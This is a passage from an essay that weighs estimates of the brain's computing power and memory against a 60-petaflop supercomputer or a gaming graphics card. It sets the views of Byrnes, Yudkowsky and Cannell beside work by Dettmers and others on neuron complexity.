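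Byrnes has since corrected the post without changing his probabilities. In June 2024 he raised his limit on the information an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised about 9,000 books. He also accepted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the spare capacity it may need for learning. The new limit exceeds the gaming card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but thirty H100s have 2,400. In December 2025 he added an example about games-console emulators to support his factor of 100, and left the estimate at 1e14.

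### Programs that already do part of the brain's work

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar figure without counting synapses. He compared AI systems with the share of the brain that does the same job. Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu, produced results comparable to a person's and needed around 1e9 FLOP/s. Drexler assigned that task to about a thousandth of the brain, which gives

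1e9 FLOP/s ÷ 0.001 = 1e12 FLOP/s

for the whole brain, or 60,000 brains in 60 petaflops. From this and other examples he judged that a machine with one petaflop/s probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity. That puts the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s or less.

The thousandth is a guess, but it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. For the brain to need 60 petaflops, speech recognition would have to take up about one sixty-millionth of it, or fewer than 2,000 of its 1e11 neurons. A more serious problem, which Carlsmith's picture classifier shares, is that the same thousandth of the brain may also help to judge the speaker's mood or think of a reply. Drexler's method also assumes that the rest of the brain does work of similar difficulty per neuron. He could compare only tasks that programs could already do, and AI developers tend to start by solving tasks that need little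 computing power.

Byrnes compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex handles language and abstract concepts, and that a 0.3-second thought is roughly equivalent to two passes through GPT-3, one to produce an output and one to learn from it. The two passes take about 3e11 FLOP. Scaled up to the whole cortex, this comes to 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of what he allows for the brain. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks the brain is highly efficient, puts the two passes at about 8e11 FLOP and considers GPT-3 and the brain roughly even. Both comparisons assume that GPT-3 was doing what that part of the brain does, although people could reason with language in ways that GPT-3 could not.

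In 2018 remarks that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano says that people once thought chess made full use of human intelligence, yet a program can beat every human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough check, a network of the kind in AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano infers that an AI no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, might outdo people at both. He calls this conceivable rather than likely, and accepts that science makes better use of the brain than chess does.

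Comparing weights with synapses understates how much computation the chess program needs. The program uses each weight at least once for every position it considers, so at 1,000 positions a second it needs 1e11 FLOP/s or more. Carlsmith's highest estimates of the computation per spike would give a bee's brain about the same figure. But 1e11 FLOP/s is still 600,000 times less than 60 petaflops, and the example shows that a human brain can use far more computation than a particular intellectual task requires.

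Chess has fixed rules, and a program can test a move by playing it out. Science is more open-ended. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a scientist also has to invent hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to distinguish between them. Mathematics falls between chess and science. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo both expected it to need less depth of thought than science, and Ngo predicted that AI would master it as it had mastered the board game Go in 2016. AI has since solved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These results support Christiano's suspicion that intellectual prestige is a bad guide to what a task requires. They support his claim about size much less, because large models produced them and nobody has shown that a program the size of a crow's brain could do the same.

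### A human-level mind on a 286

Yudkowsky's own estimate is far more extreme. When Ngo asked him how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving algorithms, he replied that a superintelligence could probably get human-level intelligence at human speed out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. He expected human researchers to find less efficient programs, and would not be surprised if their progress levelled off at AGI on a home computer from 1995. He didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

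A 286 running at 12.5 megahertz takes seven clock cycles to do an addition, so it can do about 1.8 million additions a second. Sixty petaflops is more than 30 billion times as fast. If the brain needs 1e14 FLOP/s, Yudkowsky's remark implies a k of more than 50 million.

Byrnes knows of no written justification for the claim. One objection he finds plausible is that the chip is too slow to handle video in real time, which takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. For example, a simple filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbours needs nine multiplications, at 13 cycles each, and nine additions, for a total of 180 cycles per pixel. Filtering a small greyscale picture of 320 by 240 pixels would take 1.1 seconds, which is too slow for catching a ball thrown from across a room.

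A cleverer program could check one pixel in sixteen to find the ball, which takes about 0.07 seconds, and then examine only the area around it. Human eyes similarly see fine detail only near the centre of view. The objection is therefore strong against ordinary video processing but weaker as a claim that no program could work. Memory may be the harder limit. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that a mind needs more stored knowledge than that to do what people do. The supercomputer has neither problem, so someone who thinks a 286 is not enough can still think 60 petaflops is plenty.

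### Where evolution may have left slack

Yudkowsky has argued more fully for a weaker claim. He is confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind at least as capable as a human's with less computation than the brain usefully performs. He thinks evolution built the brain from poor parts and has had little time to refine its general intelligence.

One of the brain's weaknesses is that its nerve signals are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second does so in at most about a hundred successive steps, with enormous numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip performs more than a billion successive steps a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one using the same number of operations, but the reverse often fails, because in many calculations each step depends on the result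 of the one before. An AI could therefore work out some answers through a long chain of steps where a brain has to search a vast store of patterns at once.

This argument implies a saving but doesn't establish its size. Some work, such as finding the edges in a picture, is naturally parallel and gains nothing from longer chains. Byrnes thinks the entire cerebellum is a workaround for slow signals. By his count, it has half the brain's neurons but a smaller share of the synapses, so removing it would cut an estimate based on synapses by less than half.

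Neurons are also noisy. Yudkowsky points out that precise parts can simulate noisy ones much more easily than the reverse, so a chip may need fewer operations where the brain needs many cells to get a reliable answer. An estimate of B that allows for redundant neurons already includes this reduction.

Yudkowsky's argument from energy is weaker. He estimates that the brain's computation is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because neurons have to pump charged atoms across their membranes to be ready for the next spike. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, is close to perfectly efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. General intelligence is far younger, and he concludes that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient. But a brain could waste most of its energy and still need every operation it performs. The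 youth of general intelligence is better evidence, since evolution has had little time to reduce the number of operations that intelligence requires.

Evolution also never selected for science, because science is too recent. Ngo makes this point, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees. The gain from designing a mind for science depends on how much science shares with abilities that evolution did select for. Ngo thinks specialised instincts would help a lot, as they would in football or music. Yudkowsky thinks the abilities people needed to invent aqueducts carry over to a great many other things. He warned Ngo that anyone who doesn't know what science has in common with those other things will overestimate how much easier it is to do science alone. If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's crow-sized scientist would need much of the general machinery it is supposed to do without.

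Yudkowsky also calls humanity "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", since a species that needed less intelligence for it would have done science first. This is a good reason to expect that minds could be far better at science than ours, but it does not show that our brains waste computation, because the better minds might also be bigger.

The limits on energy and skull size are mostly evidence against slack, although they are often cited as reasons for it. An animal that has to find food for a 20-watt brain, and give birth to a baby with a large head, benefits from doing more with fewer neurons and fewer spikes. These limits should make brains efficient with computation, and the low firing rates that result are a large part of why Carlsmith's and Byrnes's estimates of B are low enough for 60 petaflops to look like more than enough. The limits also kept evolution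 from trying a human brain a hundred times larger. An engineer could try one, but it would use up spare computing power.

These facts about brains evidently do little to determine k. Byrnes and Yudkowsky agree on many of them, yet the k of about two that Byrnes expects differs from the k implied by a 286 by a factor of more than ten million.

### Why nobody has found the program

If one gaming card is enough, anyone with the right idea and a few thousand dollars could have built a human-level AI by now, yet no one is known to have done so. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had reportedly sold by early 2023. This objection counts more against Byrnes's gaming-card estimate than against the claim that a supercomputer is enough, because more people have had the chance to discover a program that runs on a smaller machine.

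Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state in every newborn. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change in the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories about what the layers do, and none has led to a practically useful simulation. Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. Once it does anything impressive, he expects that between zero and 30 person-years of further work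 would turn it into a superintelligence. He now guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI as well as run it.

*We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* presents a similar view. Its author suspects that a handful of papers, about as long and difficult as Einstein's 1905 papers, could describe the core of human learning, but admits that this is a gut feeling. The author also thinks it more likely than not that the algorithm would run well enough on ordinary chips for a startup to build a superintelligence. This claim is weaker than Byrnes's, because a startup with investors can afford many more than the thirty or so H100s that reach 60 petaflops at peak speed.

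A small genome is evidence that the core is short enough for people to write down, but it doesn't show that the core needs little compute. A program of a few lines can take years to run on a supercomputer. Byrnes still depends on his estimate of 1e14 for the compute needed.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and suggests that hard problems can have elegant solutions. The 2026 proof partly supports him, because mathematicians had been searching since 1859 and a proof existed throughout. But Byrnes also doubted that language models would discover the next kind of AI by themselves, and compared them with research tools such as Google. That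 comparison looks much weaker now that AI can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not.

Yudkowsky gave Ngo an example from AI itself. For a long time, he said, neural networks with many layers didn't work, however large people made them, because the signals that adjust the weights grew out of control or faded away as they passed through the layers. Around 2006 researchers found a way to start the training that avoided the problem, and modern deep learning followed. Ngo doubted that this was a real break, because it seemed to him that neural networks had improved fairly steadily over decades. If Yudkowsky is right, computers were for years capable of more than anyone knew how to make them do.

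By late 2026, no one had found a human-level program that runs on a gaming card. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. It is stronger evidence against the view that such a program is easy to find, since Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns.

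## The view that the brain is already close to efficient

Jacob Cannell thinks nobody has found a human-level program that runs on a gaming card because the card has far too little memory for one. In his view, evolution and AI researchers have both searched widely for ways to build intelligence, and both arrived at large neural networks. He expects engineers to improve only modestly on the brain's version, so k in the formula would be close to 1 and a human-level AI would need roughly the brain's resources.

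Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* compares the brain with physical limits on energy, size and speed to find out how much AI could still improve after matching the brain. AI could keep improving quickly past human level if computers could become a million times more efficient than brains. But if the brain is near the limits, AI that matched it would already have made most of the possible efficiency gains.

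### The energy cost of computing and wiring

Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat for erasing a bit at about 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6e-19 joules). Cannell argues that no useful computer can run at this minimum, because a switch with so little energy gives the wrong answer almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about 1% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 1e25 operations. Chips need that last level of reliability. Even then, ten billion transistors switching a billion times a second would produce an error about every twelve days.

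He applies the same reasoning to wires. He treats a wire as a row of segments one nanometre long, roughly the width of an electron at these energies, and assumes that each segment uses 1 eV for every bit that passes. The result, about 1e-13 joules per bit per millimetre, is close to what engineers measure in real chips. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 1e18 nanometres. At ten bits a second, it needs

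1e18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 1.6e-19 joules ≈ 1.6 watts,

which he rounds to 1 watt.

Synapses need a similar amount. Cannell treats the effect of a spike at a synapse as an analogue multiplication, with the result represented by an amount of electric charge. The number of charged particles varies randomly, so precision equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 of them. At the brain's low voltage this comes to around 1e-15 joules per multiplication, or 0.1 to 1 watt for 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second. He gives the brain a budget of 10 watts, so by his account it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* offers some outside support, reporting that axons, the long fibres that carry spikes, may be at or close to their physical limit.

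Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. A digital computer running at the same voltages as neurons could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons do, but power use rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like circuit that draws 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would draw 10 megawatts at a billion.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each step of the energy argument. A switch may need 1 eV to hold a bit reliably, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could lose as little as 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries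 its data any distance without using any. Superconducting wires would come closer to this ideal than ordinary ones.

Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit. Brains do the same, and hardly anyone is trying to build computers that don't. He conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". DaemonicSigil is right about what physics allows, but a supercomputer from 2022 is made of conventional chips, so the disagreement doesn't affect what that machine can do.

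### Joules are not operations

A limit on the energy per operation does not show how many operations a task takes. A calculator that wastes no energy would still do far too much work if someone used repeated addition to multiply 1,000 by 1,000. Similarly, the brain could run every synapse on the least possible energy and still use a hundred times as many synaptic events as a better algorithm would need. One of Cannell's readers made a related objection, that nobody expects an AI to improve the thermodynamics of its chips by rewriting its code.

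The energy argument does put an upper limit on B, which supports the 60-petaflop claim. If an 8-bit multiplication takes a synapse 1e-15 joules, then 10 watts can power at most 1e16 of them a second, a sixth of the machine's speed. Cannell uses this kind of reasoning to reject the highest of Carlsmith's estimates. The limit holds up fairly well against DaemonicSigil's objections, because it depends on how brains work and not on what an ideal computer could do. It is not firm, though. Cannell notes that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, and less precise operations use much less energy.

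Otherwise, energy efficiency mostly affects the electricity bill. Byrnes points out that a chip using a thousand times as much power as a 20-watt brain would cost about $2 an hour to run, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, draws 42.2 megawatts (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). A 60-petaflop share of it would draw about 1.2 megawatts and cost about $115 an hour. That would be expensive for the work of one ordinary person but trivial for the work of a superintelligence. Energy would matter more to someone who wanted to run billions of AIs, though even Cannell estimates that each would need only about a kilowatt.

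### Could fewer operations do the same work?

Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Part of it is that people can recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred successive steps in the brain. He concludes that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest steps possible. Yudkowsky sees the same limit of about a hundred steps as a handicap.

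A circuit that finishes in fewer steps can need more operations. The simplest circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers passes the carry from digit to digit, as people do on paper, which takes 63 carry operations one after another. A common faster design finishes the carries in six steps but needs 321 operations. If evolution had to minimise steps because neurons are slow, the brain may also perform extra operations to save steps.

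Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* answers that chips are parallel too. In one clock cycle, a chip with 100 billion transistors can perform one operation of an ordinary serial program, or up to hundreds of thousands of low-precision operations in parallel. A purely serial program would therefore need about 100,000 times fewer operations than a parallel one to run faster. This is a good reply to the idea that a supercomputer gains much from long chains of steps, since 60 petaflops is the combined speed of many arithmetic units working at once. But it doesn't rule out a program that runs mostly in parallel and uses short serial calculations where they save the most work.

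Cannell's other evidence is that similar designs have arisen independently. Primates, whales and elephants each evolved large brains separately. Artificial networks trained on natural images learn edge detectors like those in the primary visual cortex, and some develop two visual pathways like the brain's. He concludes that large neural networks are probably "about as good as it gets", and that a far more efficient design would have to be very rare and hard to find.

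These searches were not fully independent. AI researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, and Cannell describes deep learning as reverse engineering it. They also tested their ideas on graphics chips, which favour parallel networks. Cannell's evidence comes mainly from vision, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. *Brain Efficiency* accepts that brains are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and it explicitly leaves out the methods people learn for discovering physics or designing algorithms. Discovering physics and designing algorithms are closer than vision to the work that would make an AI superintelligent.

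Cannell thinks his view is consistent with small programs beating people at board games. He argues that a tiny network can capture everything that matters in Go, so most of a brain's capacity is wasted on the game, while predicting the real world needs a large network. He estimated from how language models improved with size that rough human parity would take slightly more than 1e14 weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-3 has. If the AI systems that now prove famous conjectures are much smaller than that, his estimate was too high, at least for mathematics, but developers rarely disclose the sizes of their best models.

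### Why memory may run out before arithmetic

Cannell's memory argument challenges the claim more directly, because it applies even if 60 petaflops is plenty of arithmetic. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it to the incoming signal. An ordinary computer keeps these strengths, or weights, in memory, and the processor has to fetch them before it can use them. Engineers call the resulting delay the von Neumann bottleneck. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that a graphics chip from about 2022 could perform up to 1e15 low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes a second from its main memory, or about one byte per thousand operations.

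His argument then goes as follows:

1. One graphics chip can perform about as many operations per second as a brain.
2. It has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store a brain-sized network, so the network has to be spread over about 1,000 chips.
3. Those chips have enough arithmetic for about 1,000 brains, but a single mind can't use it all. The processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for weights.
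4. The waiting shrinks if the chips use each weight many times once they have fetched it. They can do this by running 1,000 instances of the network together and applying each weight to all of them.

On this account, 1,000 chips can run about 1,000 instances at brain speed, but a single chip can't run any. The instances can work on different problems, but they share one set of weights, so they all start with the same knowledge and skills. The commenter on Byrnes's post who designs AI hardware arrived at nearly the same number of chips, 960, by allowing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses.

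Fetching weights also takes energy. On a large chip the memory is about 3 centimetres from the processor, and Cannell calculates that moving a brain's worth of weights that far a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections.

Cannell's other figures give considerably different results. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes (TB) and a high-end chip's at 100 gigabytes, which would mean 100 chips rather than 1,000. He also says there that imitating the brain takes the equivalent of 1e16 FLOP/s. Graphics chips need that much because they work best on dense blocks of numbers, and most possible connections between neurons don't exist, so the chips would spend much of their time multiplying by zero. In the comments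 on Byrnes's post he put the requirement at 1e17 FLOP/s. With these two estimates, 1,000 chips at 1e15 FLOP/s each could run only 10 to 100 instances, and by the higher one a 60-petaflop machine would not have enough computing power for even one.

### How much an adult brain stores

Byrnes rejects the second step. He thinks an AI needs to store what a person knows, which is much less than one number per synapse. He originally put it at about 10 gigabytes or less, and reasoned from GPT-3:

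- GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss.
- He guesses that it holds a hundred times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person, which leaves about 1 gigabyte for the person.
- That knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second, a rate he thinks is too high if anything, would accumulate 10 gigabytes in 25 years. Even his later limit of "≲ 100 GB" is a thousandth of the 100 TB that 1e14 synapses would take up at a byte each.

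Byrnes suggests that the brain may use so many synapses to store so little because synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches must each learn to detect edges separately, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

He also thinks that a mind consults little of its memory at a time. If someone doesn't connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, they evidently weren't checking their memory of it. Even if a mind did check all its memory, a gaming card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

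Cannell replies that a more compact memory takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in little space, but the computer has to use every weight to find the colour of a single point. A program that stores the scene in a searchable index uses much more memory but finds the point in a few steps. He thinks language models resemble the compact network, and the cortex resembles the index.

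If so, the brain should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3, but the comparison in the previous section doesn't show that. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3 needs a tenth as many operations as the brain, and Cannell estimates that the two need roughly the same number. Yet a tenth of the brain's synapses would be about 1e13, nearly 60 times GPT-3's number of weights, so the extra storage doesn't seem to have saved much computation.

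Cannell has a better explanation of what the brain's large capacity is for. It lets the brain learn from less data, and the language areas learn from perhaps a hundred times less text than GPT-3 did. Byrnes now partly agrees. He thinks a brain may use most of its capacity to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guesses that this matters for fewer than 1% of the spikes through synapses, and that a much smaller store of the beliefs in use would be enough for the rest. A finished AI could therefore need far less memory than one still learning, although Byrnes also thinks a real AGI would have to keep learning as it works.

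Cannell also argues for a large memory by estimating that a person takes in about 1e15 bits through the senses in a lifetime and that the synapses can store about as much. He thinks this match is probably no coincidence. But people forget nearly everything they see, so the match is weak evidence that a mind needs that much storage.

### Following connections

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) compares brains and supercomputers by how fast they move information. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from the Graph500 benchmark, in which a computer searches a huge network of points and the links between them. In a brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. Grace multiplied 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time, Sequoia, reached 2.3e13 TEPS,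 so the estimates for the brain ranged from about as fast as Sequoia to about thirty times as fast.

Machines have since matched much of that range. Fugaku reached about 2.04e14 TEPS in June 2025, according to RIKEN's *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025). Nvidia took first place on the November 2025 Graph500 list with 4.1e14 TEPS, using 8,192 H100s. Its score is about 18 times Sequoia's and roughly two-thirds of the top estimate for the brain.

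However, the winning cluster's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 270 times 60 petaflops. At the same rate per chip, thirty H100s would reach only 1.5e12 TEPS, a twelfth of the lowest estimate for the brain. A small group of chips would probably do better, because it would spend less time passing messages between machines.

Brains are also still far more energy-efficient than computers. The best computer in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranking for small networks follows about 2.2e10 links per second per watt. Based on Grace's range, a 20-watt brain follows between 40 and 1,500 times as many per watt.

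### The memory of a 60-petaflop machine

The amount of memory that comes with 60 petaflops depends on the kind of computer. Fugaku, a useful guide to supercomputers of the early 2020s, has about 5,100 TB of memory, according to a Graph500 list. A little under a seventh of Fugaku would have a ranked speed of 60 petaflop/s and 690 TB of memory. That is almost seven times the memory needed to store 1e14 synapses at one byte each, but not enough to store 1e15.

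We can estimate its memory bandwidth from the HPCG benchmark. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Fugaku at 16 petaflop/s, and the benchmark's main calculation fetches very roughly six bytes from memory per operation, so a 60-petaflop share of Fugaku can probably fetch about 1.3e16 bytes a second. At that rate, it could read all 100 TB of synapse data about 130 times a second.

| | Needed for 1e14 synapses | 60-petaflop share of Fugaku | Thirty H100s |
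|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 100 TB | 690 TB | 2.4 TB |
| Bytes fetched per second | 1e16, to read every synapse 100 times | about 1.3e16 | about 3e13, at Cannell's 1e12 per chip |
| Links followed per second | 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 | about 2.8e13 | about 1.5e12 |

If the AI stores a number for every synapse, memory limits both machines more than processing speed does. Thirty H100s could hold only a fortieth of the network. Storing all of it would take 1,250 H100s, which together perform about 2.5 exaflop/s, forty times the speed in the claim. The share of Fugaku can hold the network, but its memory bandwidth is only just enough to run one mind if the program reads every synapse a hundred times a second.

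A program that fetched only the synapses with arriving spikes would move far less data, but in a scattered order that computers handle badly. Byrnes counts 1e13 to 1e14 such events a second in the brain. At its TEPS score, the Fugaku share could handle the events of between about a quarter of a brain and three brains, although it could do the arithmetic for at least 600 at one FLOP per event. The score could be too low, because most of the brain's connections are short, which would reduce traffic between processors. It could also be too high, because the fastest Graph500 programs skip many links by using shortcuts that a brain simulation could not use.

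Newer supercomputers have less memory for their speed. Meuer and colleagues list the size of the problem that LineShine solved for its ranking, which implies at least 310 TB of memory for every 60 petaflops, but only part of that memory is fast. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, reports that each LineShine processor performs 60.3 teraFLOP/s and has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in its package. A thousand of these processors would reach 60 petaflops with 32 TB of high-bandwidth memory, so two-thirds of the synapses would have to be stored in slower memory.

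If Byrnes is right that 100 gigabytes is enough, memory is hardly a constraint. Two H100s could store that much, and thirty could read all of it about 300 times a second. Computing speed would then be the limit, allowing about 600 minds at his estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s each. If Cannell is right, a 60-petaflop supercomputer like Fugaku could still store a human-level mind, but it could run only about six instances at 1e16 FLOP/s each, or less than one at 1e17.

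## The view that neurons may do what chips do only at great cost

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about memory, but both assume that a chip can do a neuron's work with a modest amount of arithmetic. Jeffrey Heninger, who has written about chaos theory for AI Impacts, doubts this. He notes that every human-level intelligence so far has had a brain made of neurons. A neuron's voltage and chemistry change continuously, which looks very different from bits switching between 0 and 1. He thinks some of what brains do may depend on these differences, in which case chips would reproduce it extremely slowly. If so, B could be far above 6e16.

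Part of Heninger's argument concerns chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which tiny differences grow until they change everything that happens later. Computers round their numbers, so a simulation of such a system soon departs from the original. He accepts that a computer can approximate a chaotic system with few variables, but says this gets harder as the number of variables rises.

An AI doesn't have to follow the path of any particular brain, though. Weather forecasts become useless after a few weeks, yet climate models produce realistic weather for simulated centuries. Similarly, if someone ran the same brain twice, with one molecule moved the second time, its thoughts might soon differ but it would be equally intelligent. So chaos can make a brain hard to predict without making its abilities hard to match. Heninger's argument also requires intelligence to depend on something that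 takes a lot of computation to reproduce even approximately, and he offers that only as a plausible possibility.

He adds that nobody has reproduced even a very simple brain on a computer. The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is an example. A shortage of computing power can't be the reason, because even at 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron, which would put the human brain at 1e21 FLOP/s, the worm would need only 3e12 FLOP/s, or about 4% of a gaming card's capacity. The obstacle is that biologists know which of the worm's neurons connect, but not how each connection behaves.

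### Dettmers's figure of 1e21

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on small computers, argued in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015) that estimates of the brain's computing power based on synapses and firing rates leave out the computation inside neurons. He emphasised dendritic spikes, local pulses that start in one branch of a neuron and may or may not make the whole cell fire. He thinks that, with these included, a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of AI system that looks for patterns by sliding small filters across its input.

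His estimate for the brain multiplies 8.6e10 neurons by 200 time steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendritic branches per neuron. He also multiplies by five twice, because the synapses and the branches each have effects that last for about five time steps:

8.6e10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.075e21 FLOP/s.

That is about 18,000 times what a 60-petaflop machine can do. Dettmers calls the figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, and the way neurons switch genes on and off.

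Byrnes argued in *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* (2021) that this calculation overstates the work needed. Multiplying synapses by branches implies a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, which would take roughly 10,000 + 250 calculations instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 240 times fewer. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over five earlier time steps twice, which would reduce the count by another factor of about 25. Skipping synapses that have received no recent spike would reduce it by a further factor of roughly ten.

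Byrnes puts the total reduction at a factor of about 50,000. That would lower Dettmers's figure to 2e16 FLOP/s, a third of the machine's capacity, though Byrnes asks readers not to treat the result as his own estimate. In a December 2025 note, he writes that he is more confident in this criticism than ever.

The criticism is convincing about the arithmetic, but it doesn't address the processes that Dettmers left out. Some of them probably take little computation to simulate because they are slow. Dettmers says the cell's genetic machinery responds to demands that change over minutes to hours. A program that updated it once a minute would do so 12,000 times less often than it updated the synapses.

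Dettmers has since changed his argument. In comments about five years later, he called AGI physically impossible on classical computers, mainly because engineers can't pack as much computation into a small space as the brain does on 20 watts. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that moving data takes more and more resources relative to arithmetic, and that graphics chips have nearly stopped improving. It doesn't rely on the complexity of neurons. Those are reasons to expect slower progress in hardware, but they don't show what an existing 60-petaflop machine could run.

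### A network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence that single neurons are complex comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021). Beniaguev, Segev and London wanted to know how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron.

The researchers began with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites, from a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the model and recorded its voltage and the spikes it produced. Then they trained artificial networks to use the recent input to predict whether the modeled cell would spike in a given millisecond.

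For comparison, they did the same with one of the simplest models of a neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them, and fires when the total is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit (one unit between input and output) could imitate that model. They searched thoroughly but found no ordinary fully connected network that could imitate the pyramidal cell. The network that worked applied filters to stretches of recent input and had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 in total. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it would score the one with the spike higher 99.1% of the time.

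A rough calculation shows why this result worries people who expect that running a brain takes little compute. Connecting one layer of 128 units to the next takes at least 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications. With six such steps every millisecond, and an addition for each multiplication, the network needs at least 2e8 FLOP/s. With one such network per neuron, 1e11 neurons would need 2e19 FLOP/s, more than 300 times the capacity of a 60-petaflop machine. The actual requirement would be higher, because each layer takes input from many milliseconds at once.

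But most neurons are not large pyramidal cells. By Dettmers's count, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have about 15 inputs each. The seven-layer network also may not be the most efficient way to imitate a neuron, and a program written with knowledge of the neuron's structure might need far less computation.

Most of the complexity comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel at the synapse that passes current only if a signal arrives while the voltage nearby is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what its neighbours are doing. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough to reproduce its behaviour. A programmer who knew this could write the neighbour effect directly into the program instead of using seven layers to learn it.

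The study also measured what a neuron can do when it receives random input, and the brain may use only part of that. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, leaves the question of which capabilities the brain uses to future work. The brain may often not need precise timing. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, according to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*. Studies of that period tried to match only the average firing rate, not the timing of each spike.

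Human neurons may be more capable than rat ones. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human cell can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single unit of an ordinary artificial network can't do. Neither ability necessarily takes much computation to simulate. A program that treated the cell as 25 small units feeding one output would compute 25 extra outputs on top of handling thousands of synapses.

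Beniaguev and his colleagues also found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, suggest using such networks to make large brain simulations more efficient. So the experiment that people cite to show that neurons are complex is also evidence that a program can skip most of the detail inside them.

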